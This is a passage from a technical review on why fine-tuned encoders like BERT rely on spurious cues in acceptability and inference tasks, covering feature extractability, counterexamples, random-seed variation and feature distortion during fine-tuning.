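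MSGS may also understate the problem because no single feature explains CoLA's labels. Its linguistic features are simple properties, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, whereas acceptability depends on many rules about agreement, questions, ellipsis and the arguments of particular verbs. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tried a somewhat harder feature, whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, but dropped it because, even without a competing cue, only RoBERTa-base could learn it. They also used the control tasks to filter out cases in which the encoder could not learn the linguistic feature well. Fine-tuning on CoLA has no such filter, and the features the encoder learns least well may be the ones it needs for unusual constructions.

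CoLA also has fewer counterexamples than one would expect from the overall percentages. In MSGS, every training sentence is relevant to the same choice between two features, and 1% is 100 sentences. A rare construction may have only 30 sentences in CoLA's whole training set. If a spurious cue matches the labels of 29 of them, there is only one counterexample, although it makes up more than 3% of those sentences. Its label may be wrong, since CoLA's labels are somewhat noisy. The inoculation experiments used only correct labels, so they do not show how an encoder would treat a single exception that might be an error.

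The generated sentences are also odd in meaning, which could bias the results in either direction. "The lawyer was sinking all canoes" is grammatical but unlike most pretraining text, so an encoder might recognise its linguistic features less reliably than those of natural sentences. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues reply that plausibility is unrelated to any of the nine features, so it should not affect a model that genuinely has a feature. The high control scores support this for recognition, but they do not show whether odd sentences shift the preference between two features that the encoder recognises equally well.

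The bias scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often a CoLA classifier relies on a spurious cue. They are better evidence that a high probe accuracy or BLiMP score shows only that an encoder could support the intended criterion. Many encoders with such scores still followed a surface feature when the fine-tuning data allowed it.

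## How ease of extraction and counterexamples decide which feature is used

A classifier can ignore a grammatical feature that its encoder contains. The best-developed explanation is in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that reliance on a spurious cue depends on how easily the network can extract the intended feature compared with the cue, and on how many training examples contradict the cue. A few counterexamples should be enough to make the classifier use the intended feature if it is easy to extract, but even many may not be enough if it is much harder to extract than the cue.

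The motivating puzzle came from language inference. A fine-tuned BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. About 90% of the training pairs with such overlap were valid inferences, so overlap was a good but imperfect cue. The encoder had the information for a better rule, since a probe can read from BERT's vectors who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

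To study the choice, they sort sentences into four groups.

| Group | Intended feature | Cue | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Present | Present | Yes |
| Neither | Absent | Absent | No |
| Cue only | Absent | Present | No |
| Intended only | Present | Absent | Yes |

If every training sentence has both the cue and the other feature, or neither, then either feature fits the labels. Sentences with only the cue are counterexamples to it, and the larger their share of the training data, the stronger the evidence against the cue.

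### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure extractability by counting the bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who has only the encoder's vectors. This count is the minimum description length (MDL), and a lower value means the feature is easier to extract. A probe's final accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a probe can reach 99% on two features after very different amounts of training.

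In the online version of the method, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and split the labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, which costs one bit per label when there are two possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to predict the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make labels cheap. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The total is

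$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\in D_b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $D_b$ is the set of sentences in block $b$. The probe $q_{b-1}$ is trained on all blocks before block $b$, and it assigns probability $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)$ to the label $y_j$ of a sentence with vector $x_j$.

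The following invented example has 1,000 sentences in four blocks and assumes that the probe gives every correct label within a block the same probability.

| Labels | Probability, cue | Bits, cue | Probability, intended feature | Bits, intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | No probe yet | 100.0 | No probe yet | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 14.8 | 0.80 | 64.4 |
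| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.99 | 8.7 |
| Total | | 138.7 | | 246.8 |

The probe ends up equally good on both features, but the intended feature's MDL is 108 bits higher because the probe needed more examples to learn it. Lovering and colleagues divide the cue's MDL by the intended feature's. The ratio here is about 0.56, and a ratio below 1 means the cue is easier to extract.

Voita and Titov showed that counting the bits needed to send the labels can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. They used vectors from the lowest layer of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network. A probe predicted parts of speech from these vectors with 93.7% accuracy, and random tags, one assigned to each word, with 96.3%. Judged by accuracy, the vectors would seem to encode the random tags better, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the parts of speech took only 173,000.

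### Twenty acceptability tasks

Lovering and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on a recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the intended feature was that the first number equals the last, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

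Their other tasks are all acceptability tasks, with English sentences generated from templates. They cover three phenomena.

| Intended feature | One of the cues | Both | Cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | \*The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" is in a suitable environment | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | \*The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
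| A question word has a gap | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | \*I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Adding other cues, such as sentence length and particular words, brought the total to 20 pairs of features. For each pair, they fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 (a network that turns one text into another), and trained a recurrent network with GloVe vectors. They started from 2,000 sentences and varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50%, running each setting three times.

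Their main measure is the smallest share of counterexamples at which a network reached an almost perfect F-score, above 0.99, on the test sentences. The F-score is high only if a classifier accepts most of the acceptable sentences and few of the others. The table shows rank correlations between this share and extractability across the 20 pairs. Rank correlations compare only the order of the pairs.

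| Network | Cue's MDL divided by intended feature's | Cue's MDL alone | Intended feature's MDL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The negative values in the first column mean that networks needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. When it was easier to extract than the cue, they tended to use it even without counterexamples. BERT and T5 learned every intended feature when no cue competed with it, so their failures came from competition with the cue, not from an inability to detect the feature. The recurrent network learned only 11 of the 20 intended features, which makes its results harder to interpret.

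### Why one learned feature holds back another

The cross-entropy loss helps to explain why an easy cue can suppress a harder feature. Suppose a classifier computes a score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures the cue and $x_2$ the intended feature, and gives "acceptable" the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an acceptable sentence, the gradient of the loss for the second weight is

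$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = -(1-\sigma(z))\,x_2$$

The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when both weights are zero and shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, whichever feature made it confident.

Suppose the cue has value $x_1 = 3$ and the intended feature has value $x_2 = 1$ in ordinary acceptable sentences, with the signs reversed in unacceptable ones. The cue's larger value represents greater ease of extraction. Its weight grows three times as fast as the intended feature's, and its value is three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score $z$. When $z$ reaches 4, the cue supplies 3.6 of it and the intended feature 0.4. The factor that scales the weight updates has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so the signal for learning the intended feature is 28 times weaker than at the start.

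An acceptable sentence in which the cue points the wrong way has $x_1 = -3$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its score is −3.2, which gives "acceptable" a probability of only 0.04. The factor is therefore 0.96, and this sentence changes the weights about 53 times as much as an ordinary one, so a few counterexamples can have a large effect. But if only one sentence in 1,000 is a counterexample, the other 999 together still raise the cue's weight about 19 times as much as the counterexample lowers it. If training continues, the balance shifts toward the counterexample, because its factor stays near 1 while the factor for ordinary sentences keeps shrinking.

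*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect in 2018. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition, in which feature A starves feature B if strengthening A lowers the trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linearised network when two features of unequal strength partly share their training examples. In a small experiment with a nonlinear network, training for longer or changing the optimiser did not make the network use the neglected feature. The experiment had no counterexamples, so the dominant feature alone brought the loss close to zero.

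### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the more general terms predictivity and availability for these two factors. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, the intended feature had a predictivity of 0.90 and the cue had 0.85, but they made the cue's signal 64 times as large. Networks relied on the cue more than the best possible classifier would.

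Linear classifiers showed almost none of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. The imbalance in the worked example above should therefore be smaller in a linear classifier trained to completion with enough counterexamples.

Neural networks' preference for simple rules, known as simplicity bias, can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data with one simple feature and several complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect.

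In *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026), Paren controlled exactly how easy a feature is to extract and how well it predicts the answer. Paren trained small transformers (the type of network that BERT is) and simpler feed-forward networks on strings of bits. Each feature is a parity, which means the network has to learn which half of the positions count and then whether they contain an odd number of ones. If the first and third positions count, 1011 has two ones in those positions, so its parity is even. Lengthening the string makes the parity harder to extract, and reversing some of the answers makes it less predictive.

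When the data contained two parities, the preference for the easier one did not last. Paren fixed one parity at 8 bits with a predictivity of 0.85, and varied the other from 6 to 12 bits and its predictivity from 0.5 to 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive parity in every case, even when it was the harder one. This fits the account by Lovering and colleagues, since a predictivity of 0.85 leaves 12,000 counterexamples among 80,000.

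A result with six parities fits this pattern less well. Five were weak, with a predictivity of 0.6, and one was perfect. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the perfect parity once it reached 10 bits. When the weak parities had the minimum of 2 bits each, the networks did not fail until the perfect parity reached 14 bits. The weak parities that were easiest to extract did the least harm, perhaps because they added fewer irrelevant bits to the input.

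The number of training examples also matters, apart from these two factors. For a single 18-bit parity and a fixed number of updates, the transformer reached 75.7% on new strings after training on 8,000 examples but only 50.1% with 80,000, because it trained on each one too few times. When the number of updates increased in proportion to the data, it reached 100% with 80,000. However, Paren's networks were not pretrained, so the study tests the general principle and not what happens in an encoder like BERT.

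### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining could reduce reliance on a cue by making better features easier to extract. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, gives a mathematical argument for cues that consist of single words. Let $X_1$ be the spurious word, $X_2$ the rest of the sentence and $Y$ the label. An encoder that learns to recover hidden words learns to estimate $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$, the probability of that word given its context. If the estimate is perfect and the context alone determines the label, then

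$$I(\Pi; Y) \geq I(X_1; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The encoder's guess about the word is thus at least as informative as the word itself. Chiang also proves that a classifier can learn from $\Pi$ at least as fast as from $X_1$. Because the encoder computes $\Pi$ from the context, a classifier that uses it relies on the context too.

Chiang tested this on hate-speech detection, where words for minorities often act as a spurious cue. A network without pretraining wrongly flagged 46.3% of harmless comments that mention a minority. Ordinary pretraining, in which the model predicts hidden words, reduced this to 25.1%. The rate was 32.5% when pretraining never hid the minority words, and 25.7% when it hid equally few words chosen without regard to the cue. Hiding the minority words therefore helped, but pretraining gave most of the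 improvement even without hiding them.

The argument applies only partly to acceptability. It could cover a word like "book", which can be replaced with another noun without changing whether the sentence is acceptable. It does not cover "has" in "My friends has to go", because the rest of the sentence does not determine whether the whole is acceptable. It also does not cover sentence length or other cues that are not words. Chiang also notes that practitioners fine-tune on complete sentences rather than on $\Pi$, so the theorems do not directly describe a fine-tuned BERT.

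Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretraining helps mainly by letting a network learn more from a few counterexamples. They studied language inference and paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). In both tasks, shared words are a cue for "yes". They tested on HANS and PAWS, two sets of sentence pairs in which that cue often gives the wrong answer. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

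| Network | Ordinary inference | HANS | Ordinary paraphrase | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT (base) | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Of the 393,000 pairs in the inference training data, 727 are clear counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the inference is invalid. Tu and colleagues removed invalid pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained encoders did no better than networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

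Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, although the paraphrase data also contains 247 counterexamples. To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained encoders directly on about 12,000 pairs from each test set. The encoders soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. So an encoder needs more counterexamples when the intended feature is harder to learn, as Lovering and colleagues would predict.

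Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but on HANS it kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary score levels off may therefore be too early. Even ten or twenty passes may leave some reliance on the cue. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported that reducing word overlap without changing the correct answer lowered the probability that fine-tuned encoders gave to "valid inference" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average.

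### Counterexamples in CoLA

A percentage of counterexamples means very different numbers of sentences in different datasets.

| Share of training data | Acceptability tasks (2,000) | CoLA (8,551) | Language inference (393,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 9 | 393 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 43 | 1,965 |
| 1% | 20 | 86 | 3,930 |
| 5% | 100 | 428 | 19,650 |

If 0.5% of CoLA's training sentences contradicted the cue, there would be about 43 counterexamples. That is more than the 20 in the 1% setting of the template-made tasks, but CoLA's counterexamples would be spread over many constructions. A construction that makes up 1% of CoLA has about 86 training sentences. If each has a 0.5% chance of contradicting the cue, the construction would have 0.43 counterexamples on average and a 65% chance of having none ($0.995^{86} \approx 0.65$).

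How much this matters depends on whether counterexamples from one construction help with another. If the encoder has a general feature for acceptability, all 43 counterexamples may count as evidence for it. If it has separate features for agreement, gaps and ellipsis, a counterexample about agreement may not help it much in judging a sentence with ellipsis. The experiments by Lovering and colleagues don't show which is the case, because each task involved a single intended feature.

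### Weaknesses in the evidence

This account would be contradicted if an encoder fine-tuned without counterexamples regularly relied on a hard-to-extract feature instead of an easy, equally predictive one. It would also be contradicted if making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning did not reduce the number of counterexamples the encoder needed to use it. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing this second prediction, possibly with extra training on parsing, and acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause.

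Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability is also not fully independent of the outcome. They measured MDL while training the whole network, whereas Voita and Titov trained probes on frozen vectors. For the intended feature, they measured how quickly the network learned to tell "both" sentences from cue-only ones. This is nearly the same as the outcome, which is how many cue-only sentences the network needs before it classifies them correctly.

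This overlap probably does not explain most of the result. If it did, the intended feature's MDL alone should predict the outcome well, but its correlation with the outcome was only 0.44 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa. The cue's MDL had much stronger correlations, −0.71 and −0.73. It also comes from a different comparison, between cue-only and "neither" sentences, which have the same label in the main task. For RoBERTa, dividing one MDL by the other barely improved the prediction. The evidence that easy cues are dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact ratio.

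The test sentences also included no "intended only" cases, because these are often hard to generate. A classifier could therefore score perfectly by accepting only sentences with both the intended feature and the cue. In the agreement task, that rule would reject "The piano teacher of the lawyers wounds the handyman", which is acceptable even though the noun just before the verb is plural. An F-score above 0.99 shows that the classifier stopped accepting sentences because of the cue alone, but it could still be using the cue.

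In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did include such cases, but in a different setting. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively if it did not. Without counterexamples, the model received higher rewards on the disambiguating prompts when the intended feature was easier to extract, which supports the account. Adding counterexamples generally improved its behaviour on cue-only prompts. Results were mixed on prompts with only the intended feature, and for most tasks counterexamples did not reliably teach the model to use that feature by itself. The results exclude runs in which training failed.

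Predictivity and availability may be hard to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose as the cue correlated more strongly with the correct label, and that the measure could miss a cue when the data contained several. CoLA probably contains many weak cues and many grammatical features, so a ratio of two MDLs alone cannot predict which ones a fine-tuned encoder will use.

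## How starting weights, data order and weight updates affect generalisation

Fine-tuning the same encoder on the same dataset can produce different classifiers, even though each feature starts out just as easy to extract in every run and each cue has the same number of counterexamples. A number called the random seed determines the random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training sentences. Classifiers that differ only in their seed can get similar scores on ordinary test sentences but very different scores on new sentence types. The way fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights also matters, because the updates can damage features that would have worked on sentences unlike the training data.

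### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. In the earlier notation, where $R_P(f)$ is the expected loss of a classifier $f$, these near-best classifiers form the set

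$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \approx \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every classifier the procedure could return. An arbitrary choice, such as the seed, may determine whether the procedure returns a member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that applies the intended criterion or one that does not.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data rewards a spurious cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a network trained on photographs of them gets its best score by using the ink. Every run should then have the same defect. If the procedure is underspecified, the runs agree on ordinary data but vary on a test of the neglected property. Fine-tuning with several seeds therefore helps to tell the two problems apart. CoLA may have both, since some of its labels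 are noisy.

### One hundred runs of BERT on language inference

The clearest demonstration comes from language inference, not acceptability. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

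All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs, and they made many of the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 test pairs, all 100 classifiers labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. On average, two classifiers agreed on 93.1% of the labels.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which covers word overlap and two related shortcuts that MNLI encourages. HANS includes pairs where each shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The table shows accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Guessing between "implies" and "does not imply" would score 50%.

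| Shortcut: the first sentence implies the second if the second... | Pair on which it fails | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| is an unbroken string of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 3% | 13% | 24% |

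Every classifier scored at least 93% on pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. The large differences between classifiers were therefore mainly on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues divided those pairs further by construction.

| Construction | Pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
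| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

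One classifier misjudged every sentence pair in which the subject and object were swapped, while another got two thirds of them right, even though these pairs require only basic knowledge of English grammar. The classifiers' ordinary test scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, too little to show which one was better.

By contrast, all 100 classifiers failed on the passive sentences, so the choice of seed made almost no difference, and trying more seeds would probably not have helped. The failure could come from the training data or from the encoder that all the runs shared. Results on the other constructions varied, but no classifier came close to solving any of them. McCoy and colleagues found that the runs relied on shortcuts to different degrees, and that none had clearly learned the intended rule.

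### How far ordinary scores depend on the seed

Small differences between ordinary scores can be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of its test error was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. The top 15% of runs on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so choosing a seed by its validation score would have gained almost nothing even on familiar examples.

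Ordinary scores vary widely when some runs fail outright. The larger BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the same task, and nearly all of it remained after the correction for luck. RoBERTa's scores also varied widely in *Persuasion Index* (2026), where its accuracy on one dataset of persuasive texts averaged 0.697 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.139. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found large differences between five seeds on several language tasks, but no seed was best on all of them. An engineer can use an ordinary test to detect and discard such failed runs, but not to detect the differences that appear only on HANS.

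### Straight lines between fine-tuned networks

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points that are equally attractive to the training program, so that small accidents decide where a run ends up. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* examined this idea using the same 100 classifiers. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the lists of all the weights in two of them. Mixing the lists gives a new network for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

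$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

These networks lie on a straight line between the two originals. The researchers measured the loss of the mixed networks on ordinary inference pairs, at steps of 0.1 in $\alpha$. If the loss rises well above the values at the two ends, a barrier separates the originals. Its height is

$$\text{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\right]$$

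where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and "sup" means the largest value along the line. Suppose two networks have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the one halfway between them has a loss of 0.60. The average of the two ends is 0.42, so the barrier is at least 0.18 high.

The researchers put classifiers with low barriers between them into the same cluster, measuring each pair by the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap. They did the same with 100 BERTs fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions.

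| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Inference, HANS pairs on which word overlap fails (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Paraphrase, ordinary pairs (F-score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Paraphrase, PAWS pairs with rearranged words (F-score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The 12 inference classifiers in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were less misled by word overlap but tended to accept any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence as a valid inference. Both are faulty shortcuts, although the second requires some analysis of sentence structure.

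*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match between dividing the 100 classifiers by barriers and dividing them by HANS score when it calls the two "essentially equivalent". Going by the averages and standard deviations of the two clusters, cluster membership explains only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the word-overlap pairs. Most of the variation was among classifiers within the larger cluster.

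Training for longer did not reliably move a classifier to the better cluster. On the paraphrase task, classifiers near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly settled there. The barriers also exist only along straight lines. The researchers found curved paths between the two inference clusters on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on HANS rose and fell. Networks along a continuous path can therefore have nearly equal ordinary loss but behave very differently on new sentence types.

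RoBERTa had no clear clusters on the inference task and did much better on HANS. The two-cluster pattern may therefore be specific to BERT, which had shorter pretraining.

### The 48 CoLA runs

The same study fine-tuned BERT on CoLA 48 times. The output layer started with the same weights in every run, and only the order of the training sentences varied. Barriers were rare, and a single run accounted for all the substantial ones. That run also had the highest out-of-domain score.

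| CoLA development sentences | Other 47 runs, average MCC | Standard deviation | Outlier, MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.601 | 0.017 | 0.600 |
| Out-of-domain | 0.537 | 0.015 | 0.576 |

The outlier was average on familiar sources but 2.6 standard deviations above average on new ones. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* takes this as a sign that barriers separate different ways of generalising on CoLA too, but acknowledges that a second cluster probably appeared among these runs by chance.

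One run is weak evidence. If the scores followed a normal distribution, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of 48 runs scored that far above the average. There would be a smaller chance, about 1 in 48, that the run separated from the others by the barriers was also the best, if barriers and scores were unrelated. But the researchers chose the training program for CoLA because it produced larger barriers than the one used for the other tasks, and nobody knows whether a second set of runs would contain a similar outlier.

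The difference in MCC also amounts to very few sentences. With error counts like those of AlMarri's BERT, correcting seven or eight of the roughly 500 out-of-domain sentences would raise the MCC by 0.04. A classifier could gain that much by correctly classifying another tenth of the 76 sentences from the sluicing article.

For the other 47 runs, scores varied about as little on new sources as on familiar ones. So CoLA's own split doesn't show the wide spread that McCoy and colleagues found on HANS. Acceptability classifiers may differ less from one another than the models tested on HANS, or averaging over many constructions may hide their differences. McCoy and colleagues could see the spread because HANS has separate results for each construction. The 48 runs may also understate the variation, since they all began with the same output layer.

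### Differences that begin in pretraining

All the BERT runs above started from the same pretrained encoder. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining as well. Yang and Park (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world where pretraining takes little compute. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and data order. The training data were statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them.

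Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from both groups. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy on familiar kinds of question was 89%, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which networks would generalise best, as only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the top 15.

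The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks on the borderline between good and poor. To find out why some networks did worse, Yang and Park trained two poor networks to match the internal vectors of a good one, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead did not improve their accuracy. The difference was therefore in the vectors and did not show in the networks' behaviour before fine-tuning.

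They partly reproduced this result in Pythia, a family of real language models with several pretraining seeds. When they matched a weak model's vectors to those of a stronger one, its accuracy on questions that combine two known facts rose from 22% to 40%. Neither experiment involves an encoder like BERT or acceptability judgements. But both are reasons to be cautious about results from the single published version of BERT, because another version, pretrained in the same way from a different seed, might generalise differently after fine-tuning on CoLA.

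### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Even a good encoder can lose some of its advantage during fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace this to the random output layer. They analyse a simplified network in which both the encoder and the output layer are linear:

$$f(x) = v^\top Bx$$

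The matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and the vector $v$ combines the features into an answer. For a training example with correct answer $y$, the error is $e = v^\top Bx - y$. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient for the encoder is

$$\frac{\partial e^2}{\partial B} = 2e\,v\,x^\top$$

The distortion then develops in the following steps:

1. The output weights $v$ are random at first, so the error is large even if the features are perfect.
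2. The gradient for the encoder contains $v$. It therefore changes the features in whatever way would reduce the error under those random output weights.
3. The gradient also contains $x$, so it changes features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The features of an input perpendicular to all of them stay as they were.
4. The output layer adapts to the changed features of the training inputs. It no longer fits the unchanged features of other inputs.

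A small example shows the effect. Let the correct answer be $x_1 + x_2$, and let the encoder compute a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. Pretraining has already found the ideal values $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the output weight only needs to become 1. But it starts at −0.5, and the only training input is (1, 0). With very small steps, fine-tuning gives these values:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output weight | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
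|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output weight reaches zero | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of fine-tuning | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |

At first the negative output weight pushes $b_1$ in the wrong direction. Once the output weight is positive, it and $b_1$ both grow until the training answer is right. Because part of this fit comes from the change in the encoder, the answer for the new input is 17% too low. Training only the output weight would have set it to 1 and given the correct answer for both inputs.

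Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks of this form that have more input directions than the training data covers. At every moment $t$ of fine-tuning, the loss on new inputs satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

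- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)$ measures how far the directions that the pretrained features respond to overlap with those missing from the training data.
- $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star$ holds the weights of the correct rule.
- $\varphi$ measures how far the starting output layer is from the correct one.
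- $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the error in the pretrained features.

If the pretrained features are good enough, a badly placed output layer guarantees some error on new kinds of input. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove the error. With perfect features, training only the output layer would bring the error on new inputs to zero. If the features are poor, $\epsilon$ is large and the right-hand side becomes negative, so the theorem no longer implies any minimum error.

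### Training the output layer first

Because of the role of $\varphi$, Kumar and colleagues propose training only the output layer first, with the encoder frozen (known as linear probing), and then fine-tuning the whole network. The error is already small when the encoder's weights begin to change, so the features need to move less. They prove that this order avoids the extra error if the pretrained features are perfect, but have no such proof for imperfect features.

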